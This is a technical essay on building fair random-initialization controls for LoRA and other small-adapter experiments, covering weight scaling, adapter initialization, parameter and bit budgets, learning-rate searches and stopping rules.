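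Pretrained matrices often concentrate their stretch in a few directions, which moment matching does not reproduce. If a pretrained matrix had a Frobenius norm of 82 and a largest singular value of 20, its moment-matched copy would have a largest singular value of about 2.6, assuming a mean near zero. The spectrum-matched base avoids this discrepancy. Matching a nonzero mean can also distort the spectrum, because a constant μ in every entry of an n by n matrix contributes a singular value of n|μ|. At width 4096, a mean of 0.001 contributes a singular value of 4.1, which is larger than any from the random variation. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that setting the mean to zero does little harm, and comparing both versions takes little compute.

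Copying the scales gives the control some of the benefits of pretraining, but a claim of latent ability concerns what the model learned about the task, which standard deviations don't contain. It makes sense to use a moment-matched base as the main control and to report a fresh draw next to it, since most earlier work used a fresh draw. If the fresh draw does better on validation data, it is the fairer control, because the purpose is to measure how well the adapter can do without learned content. Each construction also needs several random seeds, because one draw may be unusually good or bad.

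### How the adapter starts

The adapter has its own random initial weights. Standard LoRA draws A at random and sets B to zero, but the reverse also leaves the base network unchanged at the start of training. Setting both to zero would prevent any learning, because the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other matrix.

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, showed that the two schemes behave differently in wide networks. Suppose Adam moves each entry by about the learning rate η. The change in Ax is a sum over n inputs, so it grows like ηn. If B starts at random values of ordinary size, that change passes directly into the output, so η must shrink like 1/n to keep the output stable. If B starts at zero, its entries grow to only about η, so the output changes by about η²n, and η can be as large as 1/√n. Quadrupling the width therefore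 divides the largest stable learning rate by four when B starts at random values, but only by two when B starts at zero.

On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large reached 90.69% with A random and 89.47% with B random. The best learning rate was 0.00008 with A random and 0.00001 with B random. If the two arms of a control used different schemes but the same learning rate, the comparison would partly reflect this eightfold difference.

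A third scheme starts both matrices at nonzero values. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, found that this makes LoRA less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low. With T5-Base, accuracy rose by up to 10% at low rates and by about 1% near the best rate. The scheme could therefore help a random arm that uses the pretrained arm's learning rate, at least if that rate is too low for it.

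With this scheme, BA is not zero at the start, so the adapter adds noise to the base. Li, Luo and colleagues usually cancelled this noise by subtracting the initial product from W₀. Leaving it in made no discernible difference when the initial weights were moderate in size, but accuracy fell sharply once they were at least eight times their usual size. In a control, the noise would affect the two arms unequally. It can damage the learned structure of a pretrained matrix, but it only turns a random matrix into another random matrix. Subtracting the initial product avoids this asymmetry.

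Both studies tested only pretrained bases, so it is still unknown which scheme suits a random base. The simplest fair choice is to draw A at random, set B to zero, and use the same draws of A in both arms. Some newer methods compute A and B from the base's top singular vectors or from its gradients on the task. A researcher using one of these methods should recompute the starting values on the random base, because copying them from the pretrained arm would leak information from pretraining into the control.

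### Which parts to randomize

A language model also has embeddings, normalization gains and an output head. People sometimes keep these parts when they randomize the layers in between, and any of the kept parts can carry learned information.

Of the pretrained parts that a random base might keep, the token embeddings contain the most information. After pretraining, words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so an adapter that learns from "superb" that a review is favorable has already learned something about "marvelous", even if that word never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Random embeddings keep words distinct but unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 away from zero. A random base with pretrained embeddings is therefore a control for the contribution of the middle layers. If an adapter succeeds on that base,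 this doesn't show that it could succeed without pretraining, because most of the useful knowledge for a task like sentiment classification might be in the embeddings.

The reverse design keeps the pretrained layers and replaces only the embeddings with random ones, as Zhong, Friedman and Chen did with BERT. This removes word meanings but leaves the learned computation, so it isn't a no-pretraining control either. An intermediate option is to keep the pretrained embedding vectors but assign them to words at random. The vectors then have realistic lengths and clusters, but the clusters no longer correspond to meanings.

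Normalization gains are a small share of a model's parameters, but a 32-layer model of width 4096 with two normalization layers per block still has about 262,000 of them. Frankle and colleagues' results with BatchNorm suggest that this many per-feature parameters can have a considerable effect when trained. Replacing each layer's gains with their average removes the learned pattern but keeps the scale. Raghu and colleagues reset their normalization layers to neutral values, which worked slightly better than copying or resampling the pretrained ones. But BatchNorm also stores running averages of the activations, and those from ImageNet were unlikely to match medical images. The normalization layers in current language models store no such averages, so Wu and colleagues' result with the attention gains is more relevant to them, and it supports keeping the average.

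The choice of output head depends on the task format. For classification, researchers usually attach a new head and train it in both arms, which treats the two bases alike. If the model answers in words, it uses the head from pretraining, which associates directions in its activations with particular words. Many models use one matrix for both the embeddings and the head, so a control that keeps the pretrained head also keeps the pretrained embeddings. The strict control randomizes both. A frozen random head may then make it hard for the adapter to produce the right words. Training the head in both arms would fix that, but it can add more trainable weights than the adapter has.

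## When do two adapters have the same budget?

Two networks with the same architecture can take exactly the same adapter, which gives both arms of a control the same number of trainable weights as long as the researcher trains nothing else. But the arms may still differ in how much information they can store, because some weights can store several times as much as others, and a random base can keep an adapter from using most of its storage.

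### Counting weights

A rank-r adapter on a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows has r(d_in + d_out) weights. For rank-1 adapters on four 4096-by-4096 matrices in each of 32 layers, the total is

4 × 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 1,048,576

which takes up about 2.1 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Rank alone doesn't determine the budget, because the total also depends on the size and number of the matrices. In a 12-layer model of width 768, rank-1 adapters on four square matrices per layer have 73,728 weights, and so do rank-2 adapters on two.

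Embeddings are far larger. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4096, the embedding matrix has

128,000 × 4096 = 524,288,000

weights, 500 times as many as the million-weight adapter.

### The embedding problem

If both arms train an adapter but only the random arm also trains its embeddings, the random arm has 501 times as many trainable weights as the pretrained arm. The reason to train them is that the pretrained arm starts with a useful vector for every word, so freezing random vectors in the other arm seems unfair. But Zhong and Andreas's random transformers learned four algorithmic tasks perfectly with only their input and output layers trained, so the random arm might succeed without any help from the adapter. Its success would therefore not show that a small adapter is enough without pretraining. Unlike most errors in these controls, this one makes pretraining look less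 important than it is.

The excess is smaller if the model uses the embedding matrix only for input, because the row for a token that never occurs in the training data gets no gradient. If the examples contain 2,000 distinct tokens, training changes 8.2 million embedding weights, still about 8 times as many as the adapter has. If the model also uses the matrix for its output, every row gets a gradient at every step.

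The simplest remedy is to freeze the embeddings in both arms. The random arm then has to learn any relations between words through the adapter. This is a severe handicap, but it results from the lack of pretraining, which is what the control is meant to measure.

Training the embeddings in both arms also makes their budgets equal again, but the pretrained arm then has 525 million trainable weights, so its success no longer supports a claim about a small adapter. Putting a rank-1 adapter on the embedding matrix in both arms adds 132,096 weights, about 13% of the original adapter's size, though it can move the word vectors only along one shared direction.

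A task with a small vocabulary avoids most of the problem. Adding ten-digit numbers uses only the ten digits and a few other symbols. Embeddings for 20 symbols have 81,920 weights, or 8% of the adapter, so training them in both arms changes the budget very little. But these tasks are often the algorithmic ones on which a random transformer can score 100%.

### How much can one weight store?

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters in bits by training them to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a set of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per token. A model can encode a particular sequence in fewer bits only if it has stored something about it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter has stored the other 404. Tan and colleagues increased the number of sequences until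 the total number of bits stored stopped growing, and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

Most of their experiments used a language model with 2.2 million weights, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the results after 256,000 training steps.

| What they trained | Trainable weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 |
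| Rank-8 LoRA, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| Rank-3 LoRA, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| Rank-5 LoRA, feed-forward only | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| 190 prompt vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 |
| Rank-16 LoRA, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| The whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |

Four of these have nearly the same number of weights, but the feed-forward adapter stored about 16 times as many bits as the prompt vectors. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues' prefix did so much worse than their probe on a random GPT-2. Higher-rank adapters also store more bits per weight. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the number of weights by 16 and the number of stored bits by about 23.

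The estimates are rougher on larger models. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.2 and 2.0 bits per weight after 16,000 steps. Both figures were still rising, and the smaller model's adapter reached 2.53 with more training. Placement also mattered more on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where a feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight and an attention adapter of about the same size stored 0.53. The attention adapter was very sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow that difference.

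File size is therefore a poor measure of what an adapter can hold, although it sets an upper limit. Tan and colleagues' adapters used 32 bits for each weight but stored at most 3.4 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that whole language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and the estimate stayed the same when they rounded the weights to 8 bits.

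### The same adapter on a random base

Tan and colleagues also put the rank-16 adapter on a randomly initialized copy of the small model. After 64,000 steps it had stored 0.71 bits per weight, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model. The scale of the output layer caused this difference, so the result does not show that an adapter needs pretrained features to store much information.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. In the random copy, the embeddings were so small that no logit could exceed about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. The highest probability that the model could give any token was therefore

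e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2047) ≈ 2%

A token with a probability of 2% still takes more than 5 bits to encode, so the adapter could save only about half of each token's 11 bits, no matter how much it had stored. Pretraining had made the embeddings and normalization gains larger, which allowed logits of about 27.

When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the logits, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Across all five LoRA adapters in the table, the random model with this multiplier stored more than the pretrained model without it, by 31% for the attention adapter and 2 to 7% for the others. Tan and colleagues suggest that an adapter stores less on a pretrained model because it has to override the model's confident predictions before it can store random tokens.

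These were single runs on a very small model. Still, if the output head stays frozen, the researcher should add a trainable logit multiplier to both arms, since without one the random arm could fail for a reason unrelated to the task. A moment-matched base would probably reduce the problem too, because it copies the larger pretrained scales. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hazan and colleagues, in which LoRA on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training.

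### Could the adapter hold its training answers?

Before training a random base, researchers can use capacity figures to estimate whether the adapter could memorize the training labels. SST-2, the film-review task on which Zeng and Lee compared pretrained and random RoBERTa, has about 67,000 training examples. Each has one of two labels, so the labels contain at most about 67,000 bits. The adapter doesn't need to store the reviews because it receives them as input. A 73,728-weight adapter on attention matrices could hold about 150,000 bits at the small model's rate of 2.03 bits per weight, or about 39,000 at the Qwen rate of 0.53. It might therefore have room for every label, and almost certainly for most of them.

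Memorizing the training labels wouldn't explain a good test score, because the test reviews are new. But an adapter that could hold all of the labels could also hold a simpler rule, such as a list of favorable words, so its small size is no reason to think that the ability came from the base model. Even an adapter much too small to hold the answers might hold a rule that generates them, as a short program for addition does, so being too small doesn't prove that the ability came from the base model either.

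The same answers can also take up more of an adapter's capacity on a random base than on a pretrained one. The GSM8K training set has about 7,500 mathematics problems. If each final answer is a number below 1,000, it carries about 10 bits, so the answers total about 75,000 bits. The million-weight adapter could hold 28 times that at 2 bits per weight. If the model also has to write out solutions of 100 tokens each, a pretrained model that can predict most of the wording might need 1 bit per token, or 750,000 bits in all, which still fits. A random base with a vocabulary of 128,000 starts at about 17 bits per token, or 12.75 million bits, which is six times the adapter's capacity. The adapter can reduce that by learning some grammar and common phrases, but those take up space too. The random arm's adapter may run out of room before it learns any mathematics, so it is fairer to require only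 the final number from both arms.

### How much does the adapter absorb?

Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of an adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights to add three-digit numbers. At 2 bits per weight, it had room for over 4 million bits. They estimate that it stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, after subtracting what they measured in adapters trained on other sums.

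That figure excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length (EDL) is meant to measure the information that generalizes. The researcher adds up the bits needed to encode each training label just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. If 1,000 labels take 600 bits as the model learns, and the final model needs 0.2 bits per new label, the EDL is 600 − 200 = 400 bits. For the million-weight adapter, that is 0.0004 bits per weight. An adapter that memorizes random labels can store a lot of information and still have an EDL near zero.

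Donoway and colleagues report that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trainable weight passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. In the companion experiments, *Bits That Count* (2026), limits of this kind predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

This might help explain why a random base learns a task with full training but not with the adapter. If the adapter absorbed close to 1 bit per weight, it may have been too small. If it absorbed a thousandth of that, it probably had plenty of room, and the obstacle was more likely the difficulty of training through random layers. But the thresholds come from pretrained models, and Donoway and colleagues have no theory to explain them, so the thresholds may differ for random networks.

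### Adapters with a handful of weights

The million-weight adapter is large compared with those in some recent work. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and types of task, including for reasoning models. The abstract reports results only for pretrained models, not for randomly initialized ones.

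The parameters in that study were chosen at random, so a seed can regenerate their positions and only their values count toward the storage budget. If a researcher instead searched an 8-billion-parameter model for the best weights to train, recording each weight's position would take about 33 bits, about twice the 16 bits needed for its value.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA can't get this small, because even rank 1 trains about 3 million weights on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinyLoRA uses

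W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the directions that the frozen weight matrix W stretches most, of which Morris and colleagues kept two. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable, and many weight matrices can share them.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and got a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable weights and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions, reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of weights. They argue that supervised training makes the adapter learn every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, while the reward depends only on what matters for the task.

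Some of the 15-point gain may come from format. In another of their comparisons, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 weights raises its score to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing. Training 13 weights raised it from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable weights as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

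Thirteen 16-bit weights hold 208 bits (26 bytes), enough to store about 20 of the 7,500 final answers. A 26-byte program is very unlikely to solve these problems without the pretrained weights, so premise 2 hardly needs a control here. Morris and colleagues did not run one, and the obvious version would be uninformative. A random network writes random tokens, so all four of its solutions to a problem would almost always be wrong. This kind of reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem, so the random arm would fail with an adapter of any size. Supervised fine-tuning would at least give both arms a training signal.

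### Sweeping the budget

The small-adapter argument most needs a control when the adapter's size is between extremes such as 13 weights and half the model. In that range, the result can depend on the size chosen. Training both arms at many sizes and comparing their curves of performance against adapter size solves this problem.

In *Quantifying Elicitation*, a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gain they recover. With the number of parameters k on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

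share recovered = 1 / (1 + (k₅₀/k)^s)

where k₅₀ is the number that recovers half of the gain and s sets the steepness. Suppose that a pretrained base recovers half with 100 parameters and 95% with 10,000, which makes s about 0.64. Suppose also that a random base follows the same curve but needs 10,000 times as many parameters. Measured against the pretrained model's full gain, the results would be:

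| Trainable weights | Pretrained base | Random base | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| 100,000,000 | 100% | 95% | 5 |

A researcher who tested only one adapter size could report a gap of 5, 19 or 90 points for the same pair of models, depending on the size. The horizontal shift between the curves is a factor of 10,000 in adapter size throughout, so it better summarizes how much adapter the pretraining replaces.

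Real curves may not be parallel. If they coincide, an adapter of the same size works equally well without pretraining, and premise 2 fails. If the random curve starts to rise at a larger size but reaches the pretrained one, a large enough adapter can learn the task from the data, and pretraining reduces the size needed. If the random curve levels off below the target, adding weights won't close the gap, and the researcher should check the data, the learning rate and the output scale. In that case, the researcher knows only that the shift is larger than the range tested.

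The shift could be higher or lower than I(T_δ; θ), the information that the model contains about the task, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. The smallest adapter that works on each base gives only an upper bound on the corresponding program length. Like any gap between the two bases, the shift also includes the effect of ingredients such as vocabulary and grammar.

To keep the curves comparable, the researcher should adapt the same matrices at every size and change only the rank. In the example at the start, the smallest such adapter has rank 1 and 1,048,576 weights. For smaller budgets, the researcher can train a random subset of the rank-1 adapter's weights, using the same positions in both arms. The subset should come from B, because training entries of A alone would have no effect while B is zero.

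## How should learning rates be searched and training length be set?

Training choices can still make two arms with comparable bases and equal budgets score very differently. The learning rate usually matters most. If it is too low, the adapter barely changes by the end of the run, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The best rate for a pretrained base may work poorly for a random base, which may also need more steps.

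### A result that depended on one learning rate

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu et al. (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which had been pretrained on text. They trained only the input and output layers, the positional embeddings and the normalization parameters, about 0.086% of the network on one image task. The tasks were unrelated to language, such as classifying images and proteins. In ListOps, the model evaluates nested expressions such as max(4, min(2, 3)). In CIFAR-10-LRA, it receives a small grayscale photograph one pixel at a time and names the object.

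The frozen network did about as well as networks with every weight trained for the task. On ListOps, for example, it scored 38.4% and a fully trained transformer scored 38%. Lu and colleagues concluded that pretraining on language produces layers useful for many other kinds of sequence. Freezing even seemed to help, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9% when they trained all of GPT-2.

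They used a learning rate of 0.001 for everything except the protein task, where 0.0001 worked better. They did not otherwise tune the frozen network, and they acknowledged that keeping the same rate after unfreezing the other layers was suboptimal.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They ran three random seeds, chose the learning rate and the stopping point on a validation set, and measured accuracy on separate test data. (Lu and colleagues' released code had no validation set.) The test accuracies at the best learning rates were:

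| | ListOps | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen pretrained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, pretrained start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training now beat freezing on every task. For the pretrained network, the advantage was 10 to 13 points on three tasks and half a point on MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.001, the fully trained networks had been just short of a steep drop in accuracy, and on CIFAR-10-LRA any lower rate would have reversed the original finding. On ListOps, the four arms ranked in a different order at each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

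One of the original findings survived, since the frozen pretrained network still beat the frozen random one on all four tasks. That is the comparison a random-initialization control makes, but the size of the gap changed a lot:

| Frozen pretrained minus frozen random | Lu and colleagues, rate of 0.001 | Rothermel and colleagues, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.3 points | 0.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
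| CIFAR-10-LRA | 2.5 points | 10.5 points |

(ListOps is missing because Rothermel and colleagues fixed two bugs in its data that cut off long expressions and dropped the closing brackets.) The MNIST gap nearly vanished, as one would expect if poor settings had held back the random arm. But the CIFAR-10-LRA gap quadrupled, because the pretrained arm gained 16 points and the random arm gained 8. An untuned rate can therefore hide an effect of pretraining as well as exaggerate one. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as training length, so the learning rate may not account for all of these changes.

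GPT-2 had learned from text, so even after tuning, a 10-point advantage on photographs is hardly a latent ability to recognize them.

Lu and colleagues also tried a moment-matched base, again at a learning rate of 0.001. It scored 97.2% on MNIST, compared with 91.7% for a fresh draw. Rothermel and colleagues got 98.0% from a fresh draw after tuning, so better weight scales and a better learning rate may fix the same problem. On CIFAR-10, moment matching lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.5%, perhaps because 0.001 was a poor learning rate for the matched base. Researchers comparing several kinds of random base should tune the learning rate separately for each.

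### Rules for a fair search

Researchers can treat the arms equally in at least three ways.

| Rule | What the researcher does | Error it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | Trains both arms with one set of values | The values may suit one arm much better |
| Same grid | Tries the same values in both arms and keeps each arm's best | The grid may miss one arm's optimum |
| Same effort | Gives each arm its own range and the same number of runs | One arm may need more runs than the other |

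*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these errors can be. It compares standard LoRA with nine proposed improvements. One of them, PiSSA, computes the starting values of A and B from the largest singular values of the base matrix and the corresponding singular vectors. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for Gemma 3 1B at a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's apparent advantage |
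|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 4.6 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 18.1% | 4.9 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% | −3.8 |
| Each at its best | 20.5% | 20.7% | 0.2 |

If both methods must use the same settings, PiSSA could look almost 5 points better than standard LoRA or almost 4 points worse, depending on the settings. When both are tuned, they perform practically the same. The two methods share a pretrained base and differ only in how the adapter is initialized, so the gap could easily be larger between two different bases.

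A shared grid doesn't always solve the problem. If the grid had stopped at 0.0002, standard LoRA's best score would have been 17.5%, and PiSSA would have kept a false advantage of 3 points. Both methods would have scored best at the highest rate on the grid, which is a warning sign. When the best value is at the edge, the researcher should extend the grid until accuracy clearly falls on both sides of it.

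The edge check can't detect a grid that is too coarse. Suppose the researcher had tried only 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002. Both methods would have done best at 0.0002, the middle value, and PiSSA would again have appeared 3 points better, even though standard LoRA's real optimum was between 0.0002 and 0.002. Lee and colleagues used four values for every factor of ten, so neighboring rates differed by a factor of about 1.8. Wider spacing is fine for a first pass if a finer search follows around each arm's best value.

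Readers often can't check whether a paper's learning rate was close to optimal. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They counted the rate as tuned only if the paper tried at least three values for standard LoRA. Many of the papers that did tune it published only the best score, without showing whether the range contained the optimum. A plot of validation performance against learning rate for each arm would show this and takes little space.

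*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the same pattern. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and standard LoRA scored 52.8%, but standard LoRA's best score across all rates was higher than that of most variants. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, which makes up for a rate that is too low. Poor tuning can also hide a real difference. Earlier work suggested that it doesn't matter whether LoRA starts with A or B at zero, but Hayou and colleagues note that it was unclear whether the learning rate had been well tuned for each.

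Equal search effort is the best minimum for a control, and each arm's range should be wide enough to contain its optimum. It is also reasonable to search more on the random arm when testing premise 2, that an adapter so small could not hold the ability. A longer search doesn't enlarge the seed or the finished adapter, so a success on the random base counts against premise 2 no matter how many runs it took.

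More runs make it more likely that one scores well by luck. If 16 settings are equally good and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 16 scores will be about 1.8 points too high on average. The researcher can remove most of this bias by retraining with the winning setting using new seeds and reporting those results.

### Where to search

The theory of learning rates explains why the optimum moves. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

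(1 − ηλ)x

If the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature along a given direction, one step reaches the minimum along that direction. If η is more than 2/λ, each step ends farther from the minimum than it began, and training diverges. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all directions.

Lee and colleagues measured this curvature at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B and found it was about 10 times as high for PiSSA as for standard LoRA. PiSSA's best learning rate was 10 times lower. For LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times as high, but the best rate was only 18 times lower, so curvature is only a rough guide to the best rate. A random base probably changes the curvature too. Measuring it on both the pretrained and random bases could help a researcher decide where to center each search, though Lee and colleagues tested the method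 only on pretrained models.

For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines varied the learning rate in every condition and plotted the results to check that they had covered the optimum. LoRA's best rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, which offers another starting point for a search. The adapter and full fine-tuning columns of the four-cell design therefore need separate searches. A good rate for the adapter is likely to be far too high for training every weight, and using one that high appears to be what went wrong in Lu and colleagues' comparison. Thinking Machines' documentation page *lora primer* describes the reverse mistake of switching to LoRA but keeping the lower rate used for full fine-tuning.

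The best rate can also depend on the size of the adapter, which matters for a sweep over budgets. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, studied this for networks of width n. Let m be the number that multiplies BA, which is α/r in standard LoRA. When B starts at zero and the rank is large, each step changes the adapter's output by about η²mrn. Keeping that change at a moderate, constant size requires

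η ∝ 1/√(mrn)

In standard LoRA, the rank r cancels, so the best learning rate should be the same at every rank. Some recent implementations set m to 1, which makes the best rate inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. Going from rank 1 to rank 256 then divides it by 16. Sweeping the budget at one fixed rate in these implementations would change the shape of the curve for reasons unrelated to capacity.

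Experiments mostly support this. Thinking Machines found that, with the standard multiplier, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, although it was lower at rank 1. But Chen and colleagues assume that activations and gradients stay at a moderate size as they pass through the frozen network. A badly scaled random base may violate that assumption, so it is safer to repeat the search at the smallest and largest budgets, at least in the random arm.

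LoRA has several settings that look as if they need separate searches: α, the initial size of A, and the learning rates for A and B. Thinking Machines showed that under Adam (ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero) only two combinations affect training:

- α × (initial size of A) × (learning rate of B), which sets the size of the first updates
- (initial size of A) ÷ (learning rate of A), which sets how many steps it takes to change A substantially

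If A and B share a learning rate, a search over that rate and α covers every possibility. In a control, testing nine learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 with three values of α would take 27 runs per arm, plus a few more to search more finely around the best settings.

Batch size deserves less attention than learning rate. Lee and colleagues varied the batch size with PiSSA's learning rate fixed at 0.00002, and accuracy never exceeded 16.1%. Tuning the learning rate raised accuracy to about 20.6% at batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128, though results still got worse at 256 and above. The best learning rate rises with batch size, so changing the batch size partway through a study requires a new learning rate search.

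### Reporting results against tuning effort

The final gap depends on how many settings the researcher tried, and a single number hides this. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best validation score that one should expect after k trials, for each k up to the number actually run. If N trials gave scores v₁ to v_N in increasing order, the expected best of k random draws from them is

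E_k = Σ vᵢ [(i/N)^k − ((i − 1)/N)^k]

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of the k draws. Suppose that four settings give 88, 91, 93 and 94% on the pretrained base and 50, 52, 60 and 76% on the random one. Then the expected scores are:

| Trials | Pretrained | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 59.5% | 32.0 |
| 2 | 92.8% | 64.9% | 27.9 |
| 4 | 93.5% | 70.4% | 23.1 |

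Each draw is from the full set, so four draws can miss the best setting. With one trial each, the expected gap is 32 points, while the best scores differ by only 18. The pretrained arm does well with almost any setting, but the random arm depends heavily on finding a good one. The random arm's curve is still rising at four trials, so more searching would probably narrow the gap further. If both curves had gone flat, the researcher could be more confident in the final figure.

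### How long should each arm train?

The simplest rule is to give both arms the same number of steps. When the two bases have the same architecture and the same adapter, this also gives them the same amount of compute. Matching steps and matching compute differ for the cells where every weight is trainable, because each step there takes roughly 50% more compute. Neither rule counts the compute used for pretraining.

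Training two networks for the same number of steps can make the one that learns more slowly look as if it could never match the other. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained networks to find objects in photographs, starting from either ImageNet pretraining or random weights. The randomly initialized networks were behind on the usual schedule but caught up when training ran several times as long. This held even with only about 10,000 training images, though not with 1,000.

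Those networks could change all of their weights, so an adapter on a frozen random base might never catch up. Rothermel and colleagues' frozen random networks did not catch up, even after 300,000 to 400,000 steps. Still, the chance that a random base could catch up with more training is a good reason to let the random arm run longer than the pretrained one.

Small transformers sometimes improve suddenly after a long delay. In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues trained them on problems such as division modulo a prime number. In one case, the network got nearly all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on new ones. For most of that time, it appeared to have only memorized the examples. Modular addition, which Zhong and Andreas's random transformers learned perfectly, is the same kind of task, so it is easy to stop training a control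 too early on such tasks.

How long to train depends on the claim. Premise 2 concerns what the adapter could do at all, so both arms should train until they stop improving. If the claim is that an ability takes few training steps to elicit, performance at equal numbers of steps is also relevant. One long run can provide both figures if the researcher saves results along the way.

The best learning rate may depend on training length, with a high rate leading after 1,000 steps and a lower one after 100,000. Stopping the worst runs early saves compute but can eliminate the rate that would have won, so it is safer to stop only runs that have diverged. Thinking Machines plotted, at each step, the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by then. No single run follows that curve, but it allows a fair comparison of the arms at every length if the same number of rates was tried in each. It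 also helps to keep the learning rate constant during each run, as Thinking Machines did. If the rate decays toward zero over 100,000 steps, the result at step 10,000 is a poor guide to how a run planned for 10,000 steps would have ended.

### A stopping rule

A reasonable rule is to stop a run when its best validation score has not improved during the second half of its steps. If the best score came at step 20,000, training continues to at least step 40,000, so runs that learn slowly get more time. An improvement should count only if it is larger than the usual variation between seeds, since otherwise small fluctuations could prolong the run indefinitely. The researcher reports the checkpoint with the best validation score, not the last one.

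Training also needs an upper limit, which the researcher should set before seeing the random arm's results. A limit of ten times the steps the pretrained arm needed would leave room for the kind of catch-up that He and colleagues observed. Rothermel and colleagues' limits were probably too low for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, the frozen pretrained network reached its best score at step 380,000 of 400,000, so the stopping rule would have kept it running to about 760,000.

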